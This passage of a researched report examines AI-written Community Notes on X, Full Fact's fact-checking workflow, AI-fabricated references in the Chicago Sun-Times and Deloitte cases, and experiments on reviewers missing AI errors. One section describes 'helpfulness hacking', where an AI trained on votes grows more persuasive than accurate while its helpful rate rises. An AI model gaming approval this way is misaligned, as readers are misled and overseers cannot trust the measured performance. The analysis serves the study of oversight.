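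The Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes but used only 22% of all ratings, mainly because it discards work before volunteers see it. Its largest feed contained 682,889 posts over four weeks. A model that predicts which posts will receive a helpful note kept 17.1% of them. Language models drafted notes on 76,787 posts, and other models rejected most of the drafts. The system submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and 946 of those posts received a helpful note from it. Another model monitors ratings as they arrive and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

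Volunteers therefore decide which notes appear, but they choose from a shortlist that software makes by predicting their votes. If the software predicts that volunteers will dislike a correct note, they may never see it.

Across the four feeds, between 7.9% and 10.5% of posts with a submitted note received a helpful one, roughly half the 18.0% that Purnell found for earlier AI writers. The Community Writer takes on posts that fewer people have flagged, and fewer of those receive a helpful note from anyone, so the lower rate doesn't mean that AI notes got worse.

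Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human note. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. But volunteers may instead have missed the posts or lost interest in competing with a faster AI.

### What human writers still do better

Human notes remain important, by X's own account. AI writers proposed no note on 30% of the posts that had a helpful one. Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on fast-changing topics and those that need "nuanced awareness". But the largest feed X gave AI writers contained only 73.4% of the posts with helpful human notes, so AI writers probably never had access to about a quarter of those posts. The 30% therefore partly reflects which posts X showed the AI, not only what people do better.

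Li and Bakker make a similar argument for human writers, citing new situations, niche subjects and cases that depend on social or cultural context. Their data partly support this. Their AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and it lacked specialised tools to detect such content. Its most distinctive fault was correcting posts that didn't need correcting. When raters criticised a note, they marked AI notes as unnecessary 36.6% of the time and human notes 25.7% of the time. The AI had often taken a joke or an opinion literally in these unnecessary notes.

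Purnell also found that raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. On satire, 25.9% of AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 6.6% of human ones. This may overstate how well AI handles satire, because he assigned topics by searching for words in the note, and an AI note that missed the joke probably wouldn't be counted as satire. He found that people still do most of the flagging of cryptocurrency scams, a topic AI writers rarely cover.

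It is unclear whether volunteers will keep writing notes. Purnell found no sign of a decline: human writers produced about 60,000 to 70,000 notes in each full month he studied. But Indicator's *Grok, is this true* cites research in which note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. The research doesn't establish that Grok caused the fall, but people who can get an instant answer from a chatbot have less reason to request or write a note.

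### Limited raters and slow verdicts

AI can greatly increase the number of notes but not the number of human raters. Of the notes still waiting for a verdict in June 2026, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings they effectively needed. More raters would help most with these. The other 46% had enough ratings but no agreement, so more ratings might not change their status.

AI notes needed fewer ratings in Purnell's data, with 304 for each helpful note, compared with 908 for human notes. Miller and colleagues calculate that 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes go to notes that become helpful, compared with 17% for X's top human writers. But people and AI write about different posts, so replacing human writers with AI wouldn't necessarily triple the number of helpful notes from the same number of ratings.

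Purnell estimates that directing raters to notes by the writers with the best records could nearly double the number of displayed corrections. The estimate assumes that these writers' unrated notes are about as good as their notes that received a verdict, which may be too optimistic if raters already tend to pick the notes most worth displaying.

His suggestion is nearly the reverse of confidence-based routing, which saves people's time for uncertain cases. On X, no note appears without votes, so there is a reason to use them on notes that are likely to pass. But raters would then spend less time on disputed claims, where their judgement may matter most.

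Delay limits what notes can achieve. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, but posts get most of their views in the first few hours. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), professional fact-checkers also raise concerns about delay, uneven quality and the risk of bias.

AI shortens only part of the delay before a note appears. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But Purnell found that ratings took a median of about six hours for both AI and human notes. Posts reached X's largest feed at a median age of about three hours, and a tenth of them reached it within nine minutes. Unless raters respond faster, even a note drafted instantly would therefore often miss much of a post's audience.

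### Whether a wrong note can win the vote

The vote measures whether a note is acceptable to people with different viewpoints. Acceptability is related to accuracy, because a false claim that helps one political side gives the other side a reason to look for the error. But a false note can pass if both sides share the misconception or nobody checks it. One side can also block a true note by refusing to accept it. ISD suggests that the system may be unable to address controversial content while keeping broad trust.

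Volunteers' reasons for their votes suggest that AI notes have an advantage in sourcing and tone rather than accuracy. In Li and Bakker's study, raters credited AI notes with good sources and unbiased language more often than they did human notes. In critical ratings, they marked AI notes as incorrect 24.0% of the time and human notes 22.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Purnell's figures for unhelpful ratings were almost identical, at 31.9% for AI notes and 31.6% for human notes. AI notes cited more reputable sources, but a reputable source doesn't necessarily support the note's claim.

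Volunteers may also miss some errors. DeepMind's raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and reasoning, and a Community Note likewise presents a conclusion with reasons and links. A vote doesn't show whether the volunteer opened the links or just found the note convincing.

An AI trained to win votes may become better at persuading people than at being right, a danger Li, De and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". The usual statistics wouldn't reveal this. Suppose, for example, that AI writers submit 1,000 notes, of which 100 are wrong, and 20% of the correct notes win the vote.

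| Share of wrong notes that win the vote | Notes displayed | Displayed notes that are wrong | Helpful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 185 | 5 (2.7%) | 18.5% |
| 15% | 195 | 15 (7.7%) | 19.5% |
| 20%, because raters can't tell | 200 | 20 (10%) | 20% |

In the first row, the vote reduces the share of wrong notes from 10% to 2.7%. As the wrong notes become more persuasive, this benefit disappears, yet the helpful rate rises, so a company that judged its AI writer by that rate would conclude that the writer was improving.

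Only an independent check of accuracy could distinguish these cases. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 audit that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but the audit predates AI writers and covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. The comparisons of AI and human notes by Purnell, by Li and Bakker and by X rely on votes, which can't measure how often the voters are wrong.

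A useful audit would have professional fact-checkers verify random samples of AI and human notes without knowing who wrote them. It should include notes that failed the vote, because finding fewer errors in the displayed notes than in the rest would suggest that the volunteers were filtering for accuracy. It should also look for the same error in many notes, because a few AI systems now write much of what appears and a fault in one can recur across thousands of posts.

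A wrong note can spread even if it is rejected. In October 2025, a proposed note falsely claimed that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never won approval, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted.

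## Checking before publication: Full Fact's process and AI errors that passed human review

Professional fact-checkers have to open a claim's links because their organisation answers for the verdict, whereas a volunteer on X can vote for a note without opening its links. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity founded in 2010, uses software to find claims, but people decide whether they are true. In 2025, a Chicago newspaper and a consulting firm working for the Australian government each published AI-generated falsehoods, although people were responsible for the accuracy of both publications.

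### How Full Fact divides the work

| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Transcribes and collects media, labels and ranks claims | Follow the news on a rota, and watch passages the software picks out |
| Matching them to earlier checks | Compares new sentences with claims Full Fact has already checked | Ask the speaker or newspaper for a correction |
| Choosing what to check | Scores claims for how worthwhile a check would be | Decide, weighing reach, repetition and harm |
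| Contacting the claimant | No stated role | Ask for the source and offer a right of reply |
| Gathering evidence | Searches the web and finds copies of images | Find primary sources, consult experts, verify any research done with AI |
| Reaching a conclusion | No stated role | Write the article and review it |
| Correcting errors | Logs feedback in a database | Assess each complaint twice |

Software helps most at the start, because no team could read everything. Full Fact's software processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday from newspapers, broadcasts, podcasts, social media and Parliament, according to the charity's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). One model labels claims by type and removes those that nobody can verify, such as predictions, which Full Fact says cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Other models sort the sentences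 by topic and score them for "checkworthiness".

Mistakes at this stage do fairly little harm. If the software ranks a dull claim highly, a person skips it. A claim it misses is a bigger problem, because nobody knows to look for it. The rota gives some protection, because one staff member follows senior politicians' broadcast interviews each morning and others search newspapers, websites and social media themselves.

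An early version of the matching tool converted sentences into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar when the sentences have similar meanings, but it often confused different people or places. Full Fact added a component that recognises names, and later a generative model that needs fewer examples to learn from. A language model suits this task because the two sentences being compared contain all the information it needs. Full Fact's *After we fact check* describes a case in which the tools detected Helen Morgan, an MP and the Liberal Democrats' health spokesperson, confusing NHS waiting list figures. Staff asked her to correct the claim, and she did.

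People choose which claims to check because the choice involves values as well as probabilities. Full Fact (2025) calls it "not an exact science". A prime minister's error on national radio will usually take priority over a councillor's on local radio, but a less prominent claim about a dangerous medical treatment might do more harm. Staff time is also limited. Press Gazette reports that the charity has lost £1 million of Google funding and is probably producing fewer fact checks than a year earlier. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out that, because of this selection, fact-checkers don't examine a random sample of public claims. Their verdicts therefore can't be used to estimate how much of public debate is false.

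Full Fact normally contacts the claimant before it gathers evidence. The claimant can explain what they meant and which source they used, and sometimes this settles the matter. When the software flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening, a fact-checker contacted the study's author. The author corrected the report and alerted a newspaper, which corrected its coverage.

The researchers prefer data tables and legal documents to press releases, and aim for at least two sources for the central claim. They never ask a model whether a claim is true. In February 2025 Full Fact's AI team argued that no model could answer this reliably. Google DeepMind's AI rater beat ordinary raters but still got about one sentence in eight wrong, and an organisation with that error rate would soon lose its readers' trust. Full Fact also picks claims that are harmful or disputed, which may be harder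 to check than a typical sentence from a chatbot. It avoids true-or-false ratings because many claims are neither, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. A bare verdict from software would therefore be of limited use even if it were right.

Full Fact's documents differ on how many people review an article. *How we fact check* says one other researcher reviews it, and the director sometimes also reviews politically sensitive topics. *How we use AI in our editorial work* says at least two senior members of the team review it.

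According to Full Fact's *Feedback and corrections*, someone assesses each piece of feedback after publication, and a senior colleague later reviews all of it for mistakes and wider lessons. Full Fact's *Corrections Log* has 12 entries for 2026 up to 23 October. Several fix names or dates, and none records a reversed conclusion. This is reassuring, but the log includes only errors that somebody noticed.

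### What fact-checkers want to see from an AI tool

For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in mid-2024. Most didn't care how a claim-finding tool worked, since they would check the claim themselves anyway. But when a tool gave a verdict, they wanted to see which sources it had used and how it got from those sources to its conclusion. One American journalist said she would still click through to every source to check that the AI had represented it accurately.

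They also wanted to show readers this work. A Polish fact-checker said her organisation avoided paid AI-detection tools because readers couldn't use them to repeat the check. Many automated systems rely on news articles or Wikipedia, but the interviewees wanted court documents, official statistics and other primary sources.

Several interviewees didn't understand confidence scores. One asked what the difference was between 65 and 74. Another said a bare score of 70% would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as the key report coming from a scientist with several retracted papers. But an Indian fact-checker said a high score made him more confident when he already suspected that an image was AI-generated. That added confidence is reasonable only if the score is calibrated, which a user can't tell from the score alone.

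*From Trust to Truth* (2025), based on interviews in Germany and Ukraine, explains why the demands are so high. One misleading fact check among thousands of correct ones can damage a reputation, and the German media representatives needed conclusions they could defend when the public asked about them. The study also found that AI tools tend to do well on easy cases and fail on the hard ones, where people most want help.

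The fact-checkers in these interviews described what they think they need, which may differ from what makes them accurate. DeepMind's raters were least accurate on the cases the AI got wrong when they saw its reasoning and verdict, which is close to what the interviewees requested. Those raters weren't professionals, and a fact-checker who opens every source might be less easily misled. But a clear explanation makes it tempting to skip checking the sources.

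### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a 64-page summer supplement, "Heat Index", with a list of 15 recommended books. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that only five of them existed. The other ten were invented and attributed to real authors. One was *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the same supplement.

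Three parties could have checked the list. Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who used AI to produce it, said he normally checked such material but hadn't this time, according to Futurism. King Features, the Hearst subsidiary that supplied the supplement, had a strict policy against using AI to create content, according to its statement in Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. Even with that policy, someone had to look up the books to find the invented ones.

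The third was the newspaper itself. Victor Lim, a vice president of its owner, Chicago Public Media, said that nobody there had reviewed the section (404 Media, *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). Willison (2025) quotes him saying that the company had not traditionally reviewed inserts from King Features, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher. Buscaglia apologised for betraying the newspaper's trust in the content it bought. The supplement ran under the newspaper's masthead, which implied that its editors had reviewed it.

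A book podcaster posted the page on Instagram, and the novelist Rachael King shared it more widely. King Features fired Buscaglia, according to Fortune (2025). Chicago Public Media's chief executive, Melissa Bell, called the errors unacceptable and said it was equally unacceptable not to have told readers that the section came from outside the paper's newsroom. Subscribers didn't have to pay for that edition, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*.

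### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to carry out an assurance review of the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, under a contract worth A$440,000. Deloitte delivered its 234-page final report on 4 July 2025.

Deloitte's report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist, and a law journal article that apparently did not exist either. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to a journalist's enquiry that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released, the report cited Carney's article in support of design principles, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams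 Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI* reports that Deloitte also included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judge and misspelled the judge's name.

Deloitte was responsible for checking its own work, and accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Three days before delivery, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had emailed Deloitte about broken links in footnotes 1 and 9, listing them under "formatting issues". A broken link is a reason to look for the source elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the source is invented, since web pages often move.

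Christopher Rudge, a law lecturer at the University of Sydney, found the errors when he noticed that the report cited colleagues' books for conclusions that didn't fit their work. He contacted the Australian Financial Review, which published the story on 22 August. Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but complained that Deloitte had never told it AI was the cause of the errors. A model that fills in a missing title or page number can easily make one up, so citations completed by AI need careful review, even though the task may look clerical.

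The department demanded that Deloitte refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and the Finance Department later confirmed the refund, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The refund was about 22% of the contract.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) published a corrected report on 3 October 2025 and described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". More than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes were deleted, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the Financial Review's article. Deloitte also revised its summary of a court case. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 with further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

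Deloitte maintained that its findings were unaffected. That may be true if the findings came from examining the system itself. Rudge hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because other evidence agreed with its conclusions (quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*). But if Deloitte could delete the references without changing any finding, the references had made the findings look better supported than they were.

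A similar dispute in Canada continued into 2026. Deloitte had produced a $1.6 million health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador that cited nonexistent works. The firm and the provincial government acknowledged the errors but stood by the plan. In August 2026 the province's accounting watchdog said it would not investigate, a decision Canadian Accountant (2026) attributes to corporate structure.

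### Reading for plausibility and opening the source

An invented reference is hard to spot by reading because a language model makes it look like a typical reference. Allende is a novelist, and a climate novel by her would surprise few readers. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books. A reviewer who asks only whether such a reference sounds right will probably accept it, though looking it up usually reveals the problem within a minute or two.

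The people who caught the errors may not have checked the references one by one. Rudge knew his colleagues' work well enough to see that something was wrong, so an expert on the sources can catch errors by reading for plausibility. Few organisations have such an expert for every subject they publish on, but anyone can look up a title.

Neither case shows how well a careful reviewer would have done, because the Sun-Times had no reviewer and Deloitte admitted that it hadn't followed its review process. The cases also don't show how often review fails, since a fake reference that an editor removes before publication rarely becomes news. Experiments with known errors are a better way to measure how often review fails.

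Even a brief check would probably have stopped the reading list from being published. Ten of the 15 titles were invented, so looking up one at random had a 67% chance of finding a fake, and looking up three had a 98% chance. Spot checks are much less effective when errors are rare. In a hypothetical report with 200 references, ten of them fake, three random checks have only a 14% chance of finding one. A reviewer would need to check about 40 references for a 90% chance.

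Reviewers who open the source can still miss errors. In July 2026 Full Fact corrected two articles on shoplifting and assaults on shopworkers because the relevant parts of a new law hadn't come into force. A reviewer could have read the law but would also have needed to check when it took effect. Sometimes only the person who wrote a source can clarify what it means. In August Full Fact corrected an article on benefits after the think tank behind an analysis explained what it had and hadn't assumed.

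### Checks that software can do

| Question | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | Search catalogues for the author, title and year | Whether a missing work is fake or just obscure |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the full text, if available | Whether the quotation is misleading out of context |
| Does the work support the claim? | Pick out relevant passages | What the passages mean, and whether they are enough |
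| Is context missing? | Suggest related sources | What readers would wrongly conclude without it |
| Is the claim worth checking? | Rank claims by topic, reach and repetition | How much harm it could do, and what else needs checking |

Software can check whether each of the 200 references exists, so there is no need to check only a sample. It should search a catalogue rather than rely on a language model, which may also produce details of a book that doesn't exist. The match has to be fairly strict, because a loose search for one of the invented books attributed to Crawford might have returned her real one, *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, and passed the reference. But a strict search will also flag some real works whose references contain typing errors, so a person has to check the flagged references.

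*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) found a similar view among academic peer reviewers, who suggested giving AI the more objective tasks and keeping the subjective judgements for themselves. However, they were reluctant to rely fully on AI even for verification. A catalogue search partly addresses this concern because it returns a record that a person can open.

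Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. Full Fact has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on NHS waiting lists with the number of cases. One patient can be waiting for several treatments, so there are more cases than patients. If a politician cites the official number of cases but calls them patients, the source is real and the figure is copied correctly, but the claim is wrong. Software could learn to catch this particular mistake, as Full Fact's matching tool does, but only after someone has understood the statistic and explained the error.

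Publishers could also ask reviewers to record the page and sentence that support each important claim, which would make it harder to approve a reference without opening it. A reviewer who had only read the draft would have nothing to enter for *Tidewater Dreams*, and an editor could see which references nobody had checked.

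## Experiments on whether people notice AI errors

The idea of automation complacency comes from aviation and process control, where pilots and plant operators watched systems that rarely failed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributed complacency to competing demands on people's attention. It also found that people check less as failures become rarer, according to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

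*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with none. It reports that those with the aid had an omission error rate of 55% and a commission error rate close to 100%.

Editors and support agents have an easier job than pilots in one respect, because they can reread a draft. Three more recent sets of experiments tested people on tasks closer to editing and customer support.

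### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark that was always wrong. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers told about half the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an algorithm had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

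| Mark of 5 was | Fair mark | Average gap from the fair mark, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11, not significant |

The paper's main result, a gap 22% larger under the AI label, applies only to harsh marks. The 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the gap of 1.38 under the human label. The raw averages differ by 14%. For lenient marks, the margin of error is wide enough that the effect could be as large as for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

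Whether teachers thought the mark came from a colleague or an algorithm mattered less than the mark itself. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have had a gap of 3. On average, teachers removed about 54% of the harsh error when they thought a colleague had made it, and 47% when they thought an algorithm had. About half the error remained in either case, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate disagreement, since a teacher could reasonably weight some answers more than others. No group marked the work without seeing the 5, so the experiment can't show how much seeing it influenced teachers' marks.

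In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The paper's analysis attributes about 73% of the effect to the grader's perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility, which add up to more than 100% because they overlap. But the researchers asked about these perceptions only after the teachers had given their marks. The paper also reports that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more competent.

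The AI label had a significant effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but not on older, less qualified or less confident ones. Monash Business School presents this as one of the most striking findings. However, some of the margins of error overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing the groups.

Each teacher reviewed only one exercise, so the experiment tested how people respond to a label, not whether their attention fades over weeks of checking. If the result carries over to customer service, a reviewer would be more likely to let stand an unjustified refusal from an AI than one from a colleague, which would be another reason to audit refusals.

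### Six experiments on service work

Le and Kunz, of Auckland University of Technology and the University of Massachusetts Boston, tested whether people check more carefully when they are held accountable for their checking. In six experiments, 1,370 participants played the part of employees. They read the facts of a case and then reviewed AI output that got some of those facts wrong.

| Experiment | AI output to check | Planted error |
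|---|---|---|
| 1A | Four social media posts for a clothes shop | One post claimed the shop never closed, and another offered free shipping on all orders |
| 1B | A report on customer feedback | Customers had supposedly praised the colour options |
| 2 | An email about a car dealer's sale | An online-only offer also applied in the showroom |
| 3 | A customer's refund request | The report left out a missing charger |
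| 4 | A clinic's appointment schedule | The schedule left out a doctor's break |
| 5 | A letter about a warranty claim | The letter blamed the customer's power supply, although a diagnostic report suggested a fault in the television |

In the first experiment, participants with high accountability had to check everything thoroughly, submit the result to a manager and justify their decisions. Those with low accountability only had to do basic checks, and no manager would review the result. The other experiments used similar instructions.

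People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and in the first three experiments people with higher scores were more likely to accept wrong output. In experiment 1A, each extra point on the complacency measure multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong post by about 1.6 for one post and 1.8 for the other. Complacency made no significant difference to whether people accepted the two correct posts.

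The article does not give the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, so a company can't use it to estimate how many errors its own reviewers will miss.

The evidence that accountability reduces errors is also indirect. Accountability had no significant effect on acceptance by itself, only through the complacency scores. The analyses also appear to use how accountable participants said they felt, rather than the instructions the researchers gave them. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, which would produce the same pattern even if the instructions had no effect.

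Experiment 1B recruited 160 people who worked in retail to address a different weakness. Participants who felt less accountable were again more complacent, and years of experience made no significant difference. Those who felt readier to use AI were more likely to accept the wrong report, and the odds roughly doubled with each extra point of readiness. This fits the finding about technologically confident teachers, but neither result is strong enough to justify choosing reviewers by how they feel about technology.

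### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Neither the teachers nor Le and Kunz's participants had time to learn how reliable the AI was. The professional recruiters in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, did. He hired 181 of them to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants to interview for a software engineering job, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he could check every decision against a real score.

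Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, eight of which came with AI advice. The main results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each recruiter earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

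The table adds each estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI. The score out of 10 also reflects how confident recruiters were in each decision.

| AI's accuracy alone | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 seconds |
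| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 seconds |

The famous result is that recruiters did better with the 75%-accurate AI than with the 85%-accurate AI. The difference in the score out of 10 is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The difference in decisions is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the decisions.

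The difference in effort is more convincing. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. But recruiters with the 85% AI were not significantly quicker than those without any AI, so the result is better described as the weaker AI slowing people down than as the better one making them lazy. Recruiters in every group also opened about the same amount of information. The weaker AI may have contradicted recruiters' own impressions more often, and disagreements take time to resolve.

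The table also shows that the 85% AI alone would have been more than 10 points more accurate than the recruiters using it, which the paper's title obscures. The recruiters must have rejected its correct advice more often than they corrected its mistakes, so they were paying too little attention to when it was right as well as to when it was wrong.

Later experiments are only indirectly relevant to the trial. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study and its larger follow-up, people corrected fewer errors when they saw the AI's answers. Those studies varied what people saw but not how accurate the AI was, so they support the idea that AI advice can weaken checking but don't support the claim that a less accurate AI makes a better partner.

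### Five reasons people miss errors

**Rare errors.** A reviewer who finds nothing wrong for days has little reason to expect an error in the next answer. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says people are bad at finding a one-in-a-million error and will tune out. Dell'Acqua's trial comes closest to testing this, but an AI that is wrong 15% of the time makes about five mistakes in 32 applications. The teachers saw one mark, which was wrong, and most of Le and Kunz's participants saw only wrong output. None of these experiments shows how many errors people catch when 2% of answers are wrong, let alone one in 10,000.

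Reviewers may take good writing as a sign of accuracy, because careless people tend to write carelessly. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, argues that a professional tone and familiar structure can satisfy experts before they analyze the content more deeply. Le and Kunz make a similar argument, but they had no clumsily written outputs for comparison. Teachers and recruiters deferred to a mark or recommendation alone, which suggests that fluency isn't necessary for deference. Fluent writing and persuasive explanations may still make the problem worse.

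**Diffuse responsibility.** If several people handle a task, each may assume that another will check it. Le and Kunz tested this in experiment 4 by telling some participants that their work depended on a team and others that they worked independently. Complacency was associated with less willingness to check the AI's output only in the team version. The team instructions also warned that errors could disrupt the team's work, while the other instructions said errors would have little effect. The warning should make people more careful, so it probably doesn't explain the result. But participants only read about the team, and the experiment measured their willingness to check, not whether they found the error.

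To simulate time pressure, some participants in experiment 3 read that they had several urgent tasks besides the refund request. Some also received a more detailed refund procedure. Feeling unaccountable was most strongly linked to complacency when participants had both the heavy workload and the detailed procedure, the only condition in which the link was statistically significant. A heavy workload alone did not significantly increase complacency. Participants only imagined the pressure, so a real queue could have a larger effect. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the software company Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that employees paid to work fast will probably defer to the AI.

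**Loss of practice.** Part of Bainbridge's irony of automation is that people get less practice at a task once it is automated. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) notes in its summary of her paper that automation also leaves them with the hardest part. Testing whether people lose skill this way takes months, and all these experiments were short. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent roughly 11 to 16 minutes on 32 applications, at 20 to 30 seconds each. His results suggest that skill matters, because the benefit of the 75% AI appeared mainly among experienced recruiters. However, this compares different people, so it doesn't show whether AI erodes anyone's skill.

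These are all reasons people fail to notice an error. Alibaba workers putting in less effort after emotional escalations is a separate problem, because they knew the AI had failed.

People can miss AI errors even on an easy task without any of these pressures. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted patterns by their proportions of dark and light cells. They made almost no errors on most patterns, with or without AI help. Those who began with the AI's help made more errors than those who worked alone on the one kind of pattern where its advice was biased.

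### Remedies and their evidence

| Remedy | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Indirect: people often do better without seeing a wrong answer | Takes longer |
| Planted errors | Advice alone | Reviewers may learn to recognise them |
| Personal accountability | Experiments with imaginary tasks | No direct effect on accepting errors |
| Rotation between teams | Advice alone | New reviewers may know less about the subject |
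| Shorter shifts | Indirect: people miss more rare signals as monitoring goes on | No test on reviewing AI drafts |
| Smaller review loads | One experiment with an imaginary workload | Mattered only in combination with other conditions |
| Warnings that AI makes mistakes | Mixed results from experiments | People may ignore them |

Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer has the clearest rationale, since an answer can't mislead someone who hasn't seen it. In Google DeepMind's study, practised raters did better unaided than with all of the AI's output. But the unaided group never saw the AI's answer, so the study doesn't show what happens when people write down a judgement and then compare it with the AI's. Shi and colleagues and the HBS AI Institute both suggest having people engage with a case before they see a recommendation, but the institute cites no test of the idea.

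A support agent who works out a full answer before reading the AI's draft loses most of the time the draft would save. It would be quicker to record only the decision that matters. For example, the agent could read the customer's message, look up the policy and note whether the customer qualifies for a refund before opening the draft. If the agent's decision differs from the one in the draft, the agent has to work out why.

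Coney recommends planting errors in AI output, recording who catches them and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Even if this does nothing for attention, it measures the team's catch rate. Small tests give only a rough estimate, though. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

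Planting errors also makes them less rare. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 replies a week, of which five are wrong. Adding 20 replies with planted errors raises the share of wrong replies from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The software has to stop any planted errors that reviewers miss from reaching customers. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, because a team that learns to spot misspelt names may be no better at spotting a false refund rule.

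The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people are held accountable for. In Le and Kunz's experiment 5, some participants read that the company would judge them by whether they followed its procedure, and others read that it would judge them by the result, including customer satisfaction. More complacent participants said they were more likely to rely on the faulty letter, but only in the group judged on procedure. This may be because reviewers who have completed a checklist feel that the job is done.

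That result conflicts somewhat with Google DeepMind's, where a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance. The raters' actual decisions are stronger evidence than what participants said they would tend to do. Accountability may make people try harder without helping them identify which answer is wrong.

Coney also recommends rotating reviews between teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" and bringing in outside experts. American Banker cites no tests of these ideas. He argues that outsiders lack the familiarity that makes people complacent, but knowing a subject also helps people notice errors, as it did when Christopher Rudge read Deloitte's report. Rotating reviewers who know the subject may therefore work better than bringing in people who don't.

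The case for shorter shifts rests on older research in which people watching for rare signals missed more of them as time went on. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were about as accurate in the second half of the main task as in the first, but the task took 11 to 16 minutes, so we can't infer how they would do after three hours. A company could use its own records to compare how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

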